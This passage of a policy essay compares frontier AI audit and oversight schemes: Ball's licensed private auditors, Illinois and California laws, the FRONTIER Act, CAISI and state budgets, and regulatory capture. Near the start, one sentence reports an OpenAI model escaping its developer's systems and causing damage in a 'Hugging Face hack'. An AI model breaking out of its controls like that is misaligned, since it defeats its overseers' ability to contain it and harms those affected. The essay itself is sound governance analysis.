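The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their model, government licenses several private regulators, and each regulated company must choose one. Companies can switch, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to invent better methods, including some that use AI.

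Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds on their idea but makes participation voluntary. A public commission would license private bodies that have technical expertise and can show they are independent of the industry. A developer could ask one of these bodies for certification, and the body would write its own safety standards and audit the developer once a year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could no longer sue the developer for damages, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

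If a criminal used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could still sue the criminal, but usually not the developer. The developer would still be liable if a model escaped from the developer's systems and did the damage itself, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face hack.

Ball worries that developers would all choose the most lenient auditor. He proposes letting the commission revoke an auditor's licence, which would strip all its clients of legal protection at once. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax auditor, because another client's accident could lead to the loss of its own protection. But Ball himself calls the power a blunt instrument, and there are only a few frontier developers. If one auditor certified half of them, the commission might well hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would immediately expose half the industry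 to lawsuits.

Ball mentions fixed public pay scales and slow hiring as drawbacks of having a government agency do the audits, but he doesn't rest his case for private auditors on them. He acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire good people, and he doesn't treat recruitment as a problem unique to government.

Ball puts more weight on money. The federal government and many states are in debt, which makes ambitious new agencies hard to fund. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had support from both parties, yet Congress has not given the bureau enough money to enforce them, and the bureau relies on outdated computer systems. Ball thinks private donors would readily pay for a body that oversees frontier AI. He also expects private bodies to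 adopt new technology faster, and thinks developers would trust a neutral private body with secrets they would keep from a regulator.

The argument about money is persuasive for the laboratory, but it also applies to the commission that licenses the auditors, because the commission would still depend on legislators for its budget. When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for licensed auditors.

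### What Illinois, California and Congress have written

Legislators have adopted parts of this scheme. Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. California will approve and register auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would do both for the biggest companies.

Summaries of these texts often disagree. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of everything the Illinois law requires. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as limiting the audit to the section on safety frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini reads it the same way. On this narrower reading, an auditor would check whether a company followed its published plan, but not whether it reported incidents on time.

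A California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 describes a new safety commission, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives that role to the existing Government Operations Agency. The federal proposal also changed after the June draft, which put CAISI in charge, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors. Only "very large" developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, while other large developers would need a simpler yearly audit.

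| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; approval criteria due by 2028, register by 2029 | Bill | Bill |
| Who must have one | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Nobody | Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
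| Government approval of the auditor | None | Voluntary approval; compulsory registration for the audits covered | None | Federal licence |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | Developer |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | Depends on the audit | Whether the developer followed its framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
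| How often | Yearly | No set interval | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What officials receive | Redacted report | Yearly account of an approved auditor's methods and funding | Redacted report, and perhaps the full one | Full report |

The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether officials would receive the full report of the simpler federal audit, and Congress would need to settle this. One provision gives them a redacted copy. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted version, and that requirement seems to cover the audit report.

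California's SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to decide what makes an auditor competent and to approve those that qualify as independent verification organisations. A separate law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 the law will bar unregistered auditors from selling or carrying out the audits it covers, and the public will be able to report misconduct. An auditor that breaks the rules could lose its registration, and the agency could refer the case to the Attorney General.

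California has also left out the reward Ball proposed. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Developers therefore have little legal reason to pay for one yet. That could change if other laws require audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

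### From the licence to a bad finding

The FRONTIER Act's licensed review is the most complete version of the idea. To get a licence, an auditor would have to give the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the auditor was independent of the AI industry. A very large developer would then choose a licensed auditor.

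The developer would have to show the auditor unredacted documents and give it access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the auditor would have to describe any important limits in its report. Testers need versions of a model without safeguards, but the bill doesn't mention these, so an auditor would have to argue that such a version was "reasonably necessary" for its work.

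Suppose the auditor finds that a developer's biology tests would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The auditor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold it back. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor what it planned to do. The auditor would then have a week to say whether the plan was enough, and the government would receive a summary with the auditor's opinion within 30 days of the report.

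If the auditor thought the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, a power the three states lack.

The bill does not itself require a developer to fix a less urgent problem. The Under Secretary would specify by regulation when corrective action was required. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to respond or for misleading the government about its response.

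An Illinois audit ends with the auditor describing any problems and recommending improvements, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Attorney General may then have to build any case from the redacted report.

The federal review would also cover whether a framework was good enough. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it would leave that judgment to licensed auditors, so Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards that soon went out of date. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

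An auditor might therefore have to decide whether faster drug research justifies a small chance of a pandemic. A biologist can help estimate the benefit and the risk, but has no special authority to say how much risk the public should accept. Ball argues that legislators, not technical agencies, should weigh competing economic interests. The same reasoning seems to apply to a private auditor weighing lives against benefits. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by setting clearer limits in regulations.

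### The costs that stay with government

Auditors would take over the expensive parts of testing. They would hire the virologists and cybersecurity specialists, write the secret test questions and pay for computing. Developers would cover these costs through fees, so states would not have to budget for them.

But competition multiplies the fixed cost. If three auditors compete to examine the same few developers, the industry pays for three biology teams. The FRONTIER Act would let auditors subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for the result, so one biology laboratory could serve all three. A developer could then change auditors and still get the same laboratory's opinion, and a flaw in that laboratory's test would affect every company.

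Government also has to know enough to recognise a bad audit. A licensing official might have to decide whether 200 multiple-choice questions can reveal that a model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether testers need to watch people use it in a laboratory. Under the federal bill, the official would also have to revoke an auditor's licence when new technology made its methods obsolete. Both decisions require people who follow the field closely. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, which might reduce the number of permanent specialists government needs.

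These officials have no settled standard to apply. Laura Bennett, who testified against AB 1405 for the California Chamber of Commerce, called the bill premature because the field lacked objective ways to judge auditors, according to Citizen Portal. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to identify suitable standards. But the agency's criteria are due on 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may start work without approval from any state.

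Even a register of auditors costs money. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the AB 1405 scheme, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), though auditors' fees may cover some of this. The estimate was for enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them, not testing models.

The federal licensing office would have a bigger job and an uncertain budget. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office" with fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the June draft. If that is right, the government could have nobody able to challenge well-funded auditors.

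Ball designed his scheme so that either a state or the federal government could run it, but he prefers the federal government, partly because it has the most relevant expertise for licensing. A state commission would have no equivalent of NIST and would have to rely on people such as university researchers.

States could still use the work of federally licensed auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive auditors' reports and could sue developers for penalties. New York could then act on an auditor's finding about biological risk without employing its own biologist, though its lawyers would need expert help if the developer disputed the finding in court.

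### Polluting plants in Gujarat

The case for private auditors depends on their telling the truth about the companies that pay them. Illinois bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other beyond the audit fee, which can't depend on the result, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. SB 813 has similar rules on fees, as does the FRONTIER Act for its yearly audit. For licensed reviews, the federal bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to regulations.

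Such rules stop a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. An auditor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and it might struggle to replace that client because there are so few frontier developers.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants similarly chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of an alternative with 473 plants.

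About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team repeated some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had reported them honestly. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

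The trial is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can mislead a regulator on a large scale, and that better incentives can make them more honest. It combined random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The problem could be better or worse for frontier AI than for smokestacks. AI auditors may care more about their reputations, since a missed catastrophe would be widely reported. But their audits may also be harder to check. The Gujarat team could measure a plant's smoke again and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas two honest experts could disagree about whether the same AI safety plan was adequate.

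Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than others. A second team could run the same biology test on the same version of a model, or check the records to see whether a developer delayed a release as its framework required. Illinois audits, which determine whether a company kept its promises, should therefore be easier to police than the federal review, which requires a broader judgement.

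### Changing who hires the auditor

The most direct lesson from Gujarat is that developers should not choose their own auditors. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. With so few developers, a fixed rotation might be more practical than a lottery. Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act all leave the choice to the developer.

The federal bill has a partial version of Gujarat's repeat checks. The Under Secretary could order a fresh review to reproduce an auditor's findings, and could demand the full report and the evidence behind it, but would not have to do either regularly. Repeating a random sample of tests every year would give auditors a reason to be careful even when nobody suspected a problem.

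Under the federal bill, an auditor could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended a suitable repair, which the developer then failed to make. This would give auditors a good reason to report problems in writing.

The bill weakens another incentive by protecting licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over a death or serious injury that an auditor caused through wilful misconduct. Without some protection, firms might refuse to audit frontier models, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection also covers careless auditors, so their main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence.

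California could tighten its rules on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a developer within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the developer only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and apply to the company a few days later.

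Assigning auditors would give up part of what Hadfield and Clark wanted. Developers could no longer choose their auditor, so they would have less power to drop one that was slow or expensive. Auditors could still compete for the regulator's business, and the regulator could reward the most accurate ones. Costs might rise, but for catastrophic risks that seems a reasonable trade, because wasting a rich company's money on an expensive auditor does less harm than risking that a lenient one misses a danger to thousands of people.

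Repeat checks would also bring back some of the public cost that private auditors were supposed to remove. CAISI could retest a sample for the whole country if Congress gave it the money and access. A state acting alone would need many of the same specialists or have to hire a second auditor to check the first.

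## What technical oversight costs and whether a state can pay

A government needs some specialists of its own even if it relies on private auditors, and many more if it tests models itself. New York and the federal government each set aside about $10 million for frontier AI oversight in 2026. New York's money mostly funds a compliance office, while the federal money funds model testing. A laboratory that could thoroughly examine every frontier developer's models would probably cost closer to $100 million a year.

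### What governments spend now

Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that New York's budget provides $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act. The money will pay for computer systems and a team to check that companies comply. The site cites no budget document and doesn't say how long the money must last, so the figure is less certain than the federal ones. State officials had not said how many people DIGIT, the office in charge, would eventually employ.

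DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, used to be general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company. A lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that has to register companies and collect their filings. According to WRFA, Department of Financial Services staff who know technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and DIGIT expected to add more full-time employees within weeks or months.

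New York's other investment is the Binghamton University centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. That is more than five times DIGIT's funding, but it isn't a yearly budget. Capital usually pays for buildings and equipment, and a donation can be spent only once. Spread over ten years, the $55 million would be $5.5 million a year.

California and Illinois gave the work to emergency agencies that deal mainly with disasters such as fires and floods, so it is hard to tell from their total budgets how much they spend on AI. The closest figure for California is the earlier estimate for the state's register of AI auditors. In all three states the attorney general will also need lawyers and expert witnesses to enforce the law, and DIGIT's funding doesn't appear to cover them.

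MeriTalk reports that Congress allotted CAISI, the federal testing office, up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, NIST. The statement accompanying the deal, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set a minimum for NIST's AI spending ("no less than" $55 million) but a maximum for CAISI ("up to" $10 million).

CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for the current year at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years.

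The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. The ratios differ because Transformer seems to count the loan, but both imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

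Several people in Washington want CAISI to have more money. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the White House asked for $27 million for the year that began in October 2026. Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, but Roll Call reports that he called that level "insufficient". He thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

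| Office or proposal | Money | Staff and purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's DIGIT | $10.4 million, period not stated | First full-time hire in September 2026; computer systems and a compliance team | Finance.ua, WRFA |
| Binghamton University centre | $55 million in donations and capital | Evaluating AI systems and helping DIGIT review frameworks | The Paypers |
| California's register of AI auditors | $5 million to $10 million a year, estimated for an earlier version | Enrolling auditors and handling complaints | California Senate Appropriations Committee |
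| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Testing models and related research | MeriTalk, Transformer |
| CAISI, White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 34 new posts | NIST |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Current work, placed in statute | Roll Call |
| CAISI, Obernolte's estimate | About $100 million a year | Current work and new duties | FedScoop |
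| UK AISI | About $80 million to $90 million a year, from the two ratios | More than three times CAISI's staff | Transformer, Associated Press |

Nobody has publicly worked out what technical oversight costs. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million because that is the most House appropriators allow for such a bill, according to Transformer. In June, Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody could yet know the right amount. His figure is an informed guess, but it is plausible because UK AISI does similar work on a slightly smaller budget.

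Congress had not settled CAISI's 2027 budget by late November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $1.3 billion for NIST in the House bill and also no figure for CAISI. The government was then running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). Such laws generally hold spending near the previous year's level, which is about $10 million for CAISI.

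### What another $16 million would buy

NIST's request is the most detailed public account of how a testing office spends its money. NIST asks for $16 million on top of a base of $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would fund rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million would fund research and published evaluations. Gates and Szakal's slides give a total of $28 million instead of $27 million, probably because they leave out an adjustment for inflation.

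The money would create 34 posts, including five scientists to evaluate models, five AI research scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity. None of the posts has biology in its title, although NIST gives chemical and biological threats as one reason for the increase. CAISI would presumably hire outside experts for some of the work on those threats, as it did when it worked with Scale AI on the chemistry test.

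Salaries and benefits make up only $5.1 million of the increase, or just under a third. Another $3 million would pay for research contracts, $2.1 million for other outside services and $1.8 million for equipment. NIST expects the 34 posts to provide 25 full-time workers in the first year, because hiring takes time. Each of those workers would cost about $200,000 in pay and benefits, but about $640,000 with contracts, equipment and other expenses included. A state that budgeted only for its testers' salaries would fall far short of the full cost.

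NIST also predicts that CAISI would issue eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. From 2029, it would issue twelve a year with the increase and five without. If the extra money paid only for these reports, each additional one would cost $4 million in 2027 and about $2.3 million from 2029. The money would also pay for other things, including tests that never lead to a published report, so these figures are upper limits on the cost of one evaluation.

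Another reason publications are a poor measure of CAISI's output is that, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. CAISI could carry out all eight evaluations and publish none of them.

### One laboratory or ten

A simple formula separates the cost of having a laboratory from the cost of using it:

total cost = F + v × n

F is the fixed cost of specialists in each field, secret test questions and secure computers. The number of developers is n, and v is the added cost of overseeing each one, which covers running the tests on its models, reading its framework and questioning its staff.

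Suppose the fixed cost F is $100 million a year and the cost per developer v is $2 million. Overseeing eight developers would cost $116 million a year, and overseeing sixteen would cost $132 million, only 14% more. Wyoming would have to pay as much as New York, because F, v and the number of developers n don't depend on the size of the state.

The cost per person depends on how many people share it. The fixed cost alone of a state laboratory would be about $5 a year for each New Yorker, $2.50 for each Californian, and $170 for each resident of Wyoming, which has fewer than 600,000 people. For a national laboratory, it would be about 30 cents a year for each American.

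A large state could afford a laboratory if its legislators were willing to fund one. New York's budget is well over $200 billion a year, and a $100 million laboratory would take less than 0.05% of that. California's economy is roughly the size of the United Kingdom's, and the British government already funds UK AISI. Legislators might still decline because much of the benefit would go to people in other states.

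If ten states each copied the laboratory, they would spend $1 billion in total and need ten times as many specialists. A second team sometimes notices what the first one missed, but a tenth team running similar biology tests on the same model would add very little. The developer would also have to give ten groups of outsiders access to its most sensitive systems.

NIST's figures fit the formula badly. If $11 million pays for four published reports and $27 million pays for eight, then each report costs $4 million and the fixed cost is minus $5 million, which is impossible. With the targets for 2029, the fixed cost is roughly zero. Taken literally, this would mean that a large testing office spends no less per report than a small one.

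More likely, CAISI has not yet built the full laboratory. Much of the increase would go to new staff and equipment that CAISI could use on every later model, so that spending is a fixed cost, even though NIST measures the result by the number of reports. Still, the $100 million figure is an assumption. If a good laboratory needed only $30 million a year, the cost would fall to $1.50 per New Yorker and about $50 per Wyoming resident. New York could then easily pay for one, but Wyoming would still have little reason to.

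### Sending the bill to developers

A state can charge AI developers instead of its residents, as New York does through a levy on large developers that the RAISE Act calls an assessment. For illustration, if eight developers split DIGIT's $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.3 million.

Each developer would pay $12.5 million toward a $100 million laboratory. That is about 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $65 billion a year, but 2.5% for one at the $500 million threshold. The charge could be significant for a young company, particularly one still losing money.

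A charge based on revenue would be fairer. If the eight companies earned $200 billion between them, a rate of 0.05% would raise the same $100 million. The company at the threshold would pay $250,000, and the one with $65 billion in revenue would pay $32.5 million. The state would have to decide which revenue to count, since a company such as Google earns most of its money from products other than frontier models.

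Assessments would remove the disadvantage of a small population, because developers would pay instead of residents. Wyoming could in principle charge the same eight companies the same $12.5 million each. But if ten states did this separately, each company would owe $125 million a year, a quarter of revenue for a company at the threshold. A small state would also struggle to collect a large charge, because a developer could stop selling there much more easily than in New York or California.

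Even in New York, a levy on only eight companies would be a fragile source of income. If one stopped developing frontier models, the other seven would have to pay 14% more to keep the laboratory open. The laboratory also has to hire people and buy equipment before it can test anything, so the state would probably need to advance the first year's funding and recover it later. A regulator funded by eight companies also has to make sure they don't gain influence over its work.

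These problems look manageable with a fixed formula in law and a reserve fund. For a state such as New York, an assessment is therefore the most realistic way to pay for testing, although it would not make the specialists easier to find.

### Whether money can hire the testers

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit, especially people who can test AI models, because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants experts to join for "tours of duty". Short stays would bring in people who don't want a government career, but agencies would constantly have to train replacements, and some testers would go back to the companies they had been examining.

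According to NIST's salary list, twenty of the new federal scientific and professional posts would pay $143,913 a year, and ten senior ones would pay $169,279. These are good salaries by most standards, but Kratsios argues that the same people have much better offers.

Tripling the pay for those thirty posts would raise their combined salaries from $4.6 million to $13.7 million. The new total would exceed CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation, but an office with a budget of $100 million could manage the extra $9 million. An office with enough money can therefore solve much of the shortage by raising salaries, if its pay rules allow it. Government pay scales often don't, and H.R. 9363 would also limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too.

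Pay is also only part of what attracts technical staff. Even with a budget of $10 million a year, CAISI employs what Transformer calls some of Washington's strongest technical talent, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. CAISI's staff can test important models with the developers' cooperation, which few other jobs outside the companies offer.

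CAISI has had more trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). By November the Associated Press was reporting further departures and that CAISI still had no permanent leader. A higher salary would not have kept Burns in his job, and political interference may deter good candidates who would accept the pay.

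UK AISI is some evidence that a well-funded government office can hire enough people to do useful work. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. The comparison is weak evidence, because developers choose what to put in those reports and CAISI may have told them about problems privately. UK AISI also has close ties to the rest of the British government, so funding may not be the only reason for its results.

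A state would recruit from the same small group of people. It could offer some advantages, such as a job that doesn't depend on who is president. A university centre like Binghamton's may be able to pay outside the civil service scale, and could ask a virologist to spend one day a week reviewing safety plans while keeping a teaching post. But New York can't yet promise testers access to unreleased models, and the best candidates may well care more about that access than about an extra $30,000.

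For a single national laboratory, money is a tighter limit than people, since Britain has shown that a country can assemble a capable team for $80 million to $90 million a year. One large state with an ample budget could probably do the same, though more slowly. With ten laboratories, the tighter limit would be people. If each of ten states tried to fill just the 34 posts that CAISI wants to add, they would need 340 recruits in total. They would bid up salaries and hire from one another, from CAISI and from the auditors, and the country would have hardly any more experts than before.

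### New York's $10 million and Washington's

Defenders of state regulation can fairly object that the federal government isn't paying for a proper laboratory either. CAISI's appropriation is slightly smaller than the sum reported for New York, and it hasn't grown in three years. These figures seem to offer little reason to transfer the work to the federal government.

The objection is a good answer to the claim that the country already has an adequate federal laboratory. If Congress blocked the state laws and left CAISI's funding at $10 million, the public would lose the states' disclosure rules and get no extra testing. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that even the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would leave CAISI doing much the same work as now, only slightly better and slightly more of it.

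But CAISI can do more than DIGIT on a similar budget. DIGIT has to pay for its computer systems and hire its first staff, while CAISI already has experienced testers and working relationships with developers. CAISI is also part of an agency with 150 posts in biotechnology and 199 in cybersecurity and privacy, so it can ask colleagues questions that DIGIT would have to take to a consultant. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security expertise.

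Congress could also weaken that advantage. The budget request that would more than double CAISI's funding would also cut NIST's biotechnology programme by 35%, to $38 million, and take $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy. The House version gives NIST's laboratories about as little overall as the White House requested. CAISI could end up with more testers of its own but fewer experts elsewhere in NIST to consult.

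Catching up would still cost much less per person for the federal government than for New York. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million would cost each American less than 30 cents a year, while a similar increase for New York would cost each resident about $4.50. So the objection shows that Congress has chosen not to pay, not that a state would do the job more efficiently. If Congress keeps refusing, a state laboratory would be far better than none, and New York could fund the increase by charging eight developers about $11 million each.

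### Which tasks a state can pay for

NIST's costs can be used to estimate the cost of each of the five tasks. The staffing levels are illustrative, and a state that paid more than NIST to attract specialists would need a larger budget.

| Task | Rough yearly cost | Large state | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive filings | Under $1 million | Can pay now | Can pay now |
| 2. Judge frameworks | About $2 million | Can pay now, if it can hire | Should share |
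| 3. Handle and investigate incidents | About $4 million | Can pay for a small team now | Can read reports, but should share investigators |
| 4. Test models | About $100 million | Needs assessments or partners | Cannot |
| 5. Check auditors | About $2 million to read reports; $12 million more to repeat tests | Can read now; needs assessments or partners to repeat tests | Should share the reading; cannot repeat tests |

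Four employees could run a registration portal and handle the filings for about $800,000 in pay and benefits. Any state could afford this, and a small state could copy the forms that New York or California has already written.

Judging frameworks takes a broader team. Two specialists each in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and machine learning, plus two lawyers, would cost about $2 million a year. New York's $10.4 million would cover them if the state provides that much every year. Wyoming could afford the team too, at about $3.40 per resident, but it would struggle to persuade eight sought-after specialists to move there and reread frameworks that New York's reviewers had already studied. It would do better to pay New York a small fee for a copy of the review.

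Incident work is harder to plan because a state might receive no serious reports for a year and then two in a week. Six engineers with computers and outside help would cost about $3.8 million at NIST's full cost per worker. Adding the filing clerks and framework reviewers would bring New York's total cost to roughly $6.7 million, leaving about $3.7 million of the $10.4 million for computer systems. Six engineers could reconstruct an ordinary failure from a developer's logs, but they would struggle with something like the Hugging Face hack, so the state would want an agreement to borrow people from CAISI or another state in an emergency.

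A large state's present budget clearly can't cover independent testing. New York could raise the money through assessments or share the cost. If California, New York and Illinois built one laboratory together, it would cost about $1.40 per resident, and they would hire one team instead of three. New York could also start with a single subject, such as cybersecurity, and use the Binghamton centre's equipment. That would be cheaper, but someone else would have to test for biological risks. A small state can't sensibly build any of this, though it could help pay for a shared laboratory in return for the results.

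A state that already employs a team to judge frameworks could have the same team read auditors' reports and working papers, so looking for weak methods would cost little extra. Repeating the tests would cost far more. At about $3 million per evaluation, the middle of the range derived from NIST's figures, retesting four models a year would cost $12 million. That is more than New York has reportedly set aside for the RAISE Act, but split evenly among eight developers, it would be only $1.5 million each.

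## Whether states or Washington are easier for interest groups to capture

A state laboratory funded by a levy on eight developers would depend on those companies for its income. A federal one would depend on Congress, and the same companies and their investors spend heavily on congressional elections. Either could end up protecting the industry it was supposed to examine.

Outsiders can influence a regulator in several ways:

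- Developers may steer it towards their own interests.
- Another organised group, such as a trade union, may do the same.
- Elected politicians may overrule its experts, which they often have every right to do.
- It may rely so heavily on developers for information and staff that it comes to see risks as they do, even if nobody lobbies it.

To show capture, one needs evidence that officials served a group at the public's expense and would have decided differently without its influence. Lobbying alone isn't capture, since companies and campaigners are entitled to argue for the laws they want. It is hard to prove that a group's influence changed a decision because a governor rarely admits to changing a law to please a donor.

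### Why a small industry can beat a large public

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate his article with the idea.

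Stigler's explanation starts with the time and effort a voter needs to follow an issue. Suppose a safety rule would cost eight developers $10 million each and be worth $10 to each of 20 million New Yorkers. The public would gain $200 million and the companies would lose $80 million. But few people would spend an afternoon studying a bill to gain $10, while a company would readily hire a lobbyist to save $10 million. Political parties need votes and money, and the companies can offer the money. Stigler also suspected that concentrated industries can put more into a campaign, because an industry with thousands of members has trouble stopping some from leaving the work to others.

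Stigler found examples of capture at both levels of government. The federal Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938. In the states, railways used weight limits to hold back trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across 48 states, he found that limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where trains made longer journeys that trucks couldn't easily replace, and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The link with better roads could simply mean that states were protecting weak ones, so the public interest may have played some part too.

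An otherwise admiring reassessment in ProMarket says Stigler "overclaims". According to Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of Stigler's argument, in which a rule can improve safety and still favour large companies. For instance, proving that a new drug works costs a small company proportionately more than a large one.

The version of capture in which established companies support regulation to keep out new rivals fits the state frontier laws poorly, because these laws place their heavier duties only on large developers and mostly exempt newcomers. Supporting such a law gives a large developer little protection from new rivals. It could gain more by keeping its own obligations light.

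### Madison's argument for a larger republic

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), James Madison argued that the Union would resist faction better than the states because it was larger. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared interest conflicts with other people's rights or the good of the community. A larger country contains more groups, he reasoned, so any one of them is less likely to form a majority, and its members will find it harder to act together.

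Madison worried mainly about majorities. He expected voters to defeat a minority, though he admitted that it could "clog the administration". Eight developers are a tiny minority, and the size of the country doesn't make it hard for them to find one another, because they already operate nationally and can hire lobbyists in Albany, Sacramento and Washington. A larger republic brings in more groups to oppose them, but it does little to stop them organising.

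Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), tested Madison's claim with a mathematical model of elections. Two parties compete for voters. Informed voters judge the parties' policies, and campaign spending sways the rest. A lobby of rich citizens offers each party money in return for friendlier policies. When a party chooses its policy, it gives the lobby's class some extra weight:

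extra weight = ℓ × χ × G

Here ℓ is the share of the class that contributes to the lobby. χ is how effectively campaign money wins votes, and it rises with the share of uninformed voters. G is the party's chance of winning, which matters because only the winner can deliver a policy.

If ℓ is 0.5 and χ is 0.4, a party with an even chance of winning gives the class an extra weight of 0.1, and a party with a 90% chance gives it 0.18. The lobby therefore gets more from a dominant party than from one in a close race.

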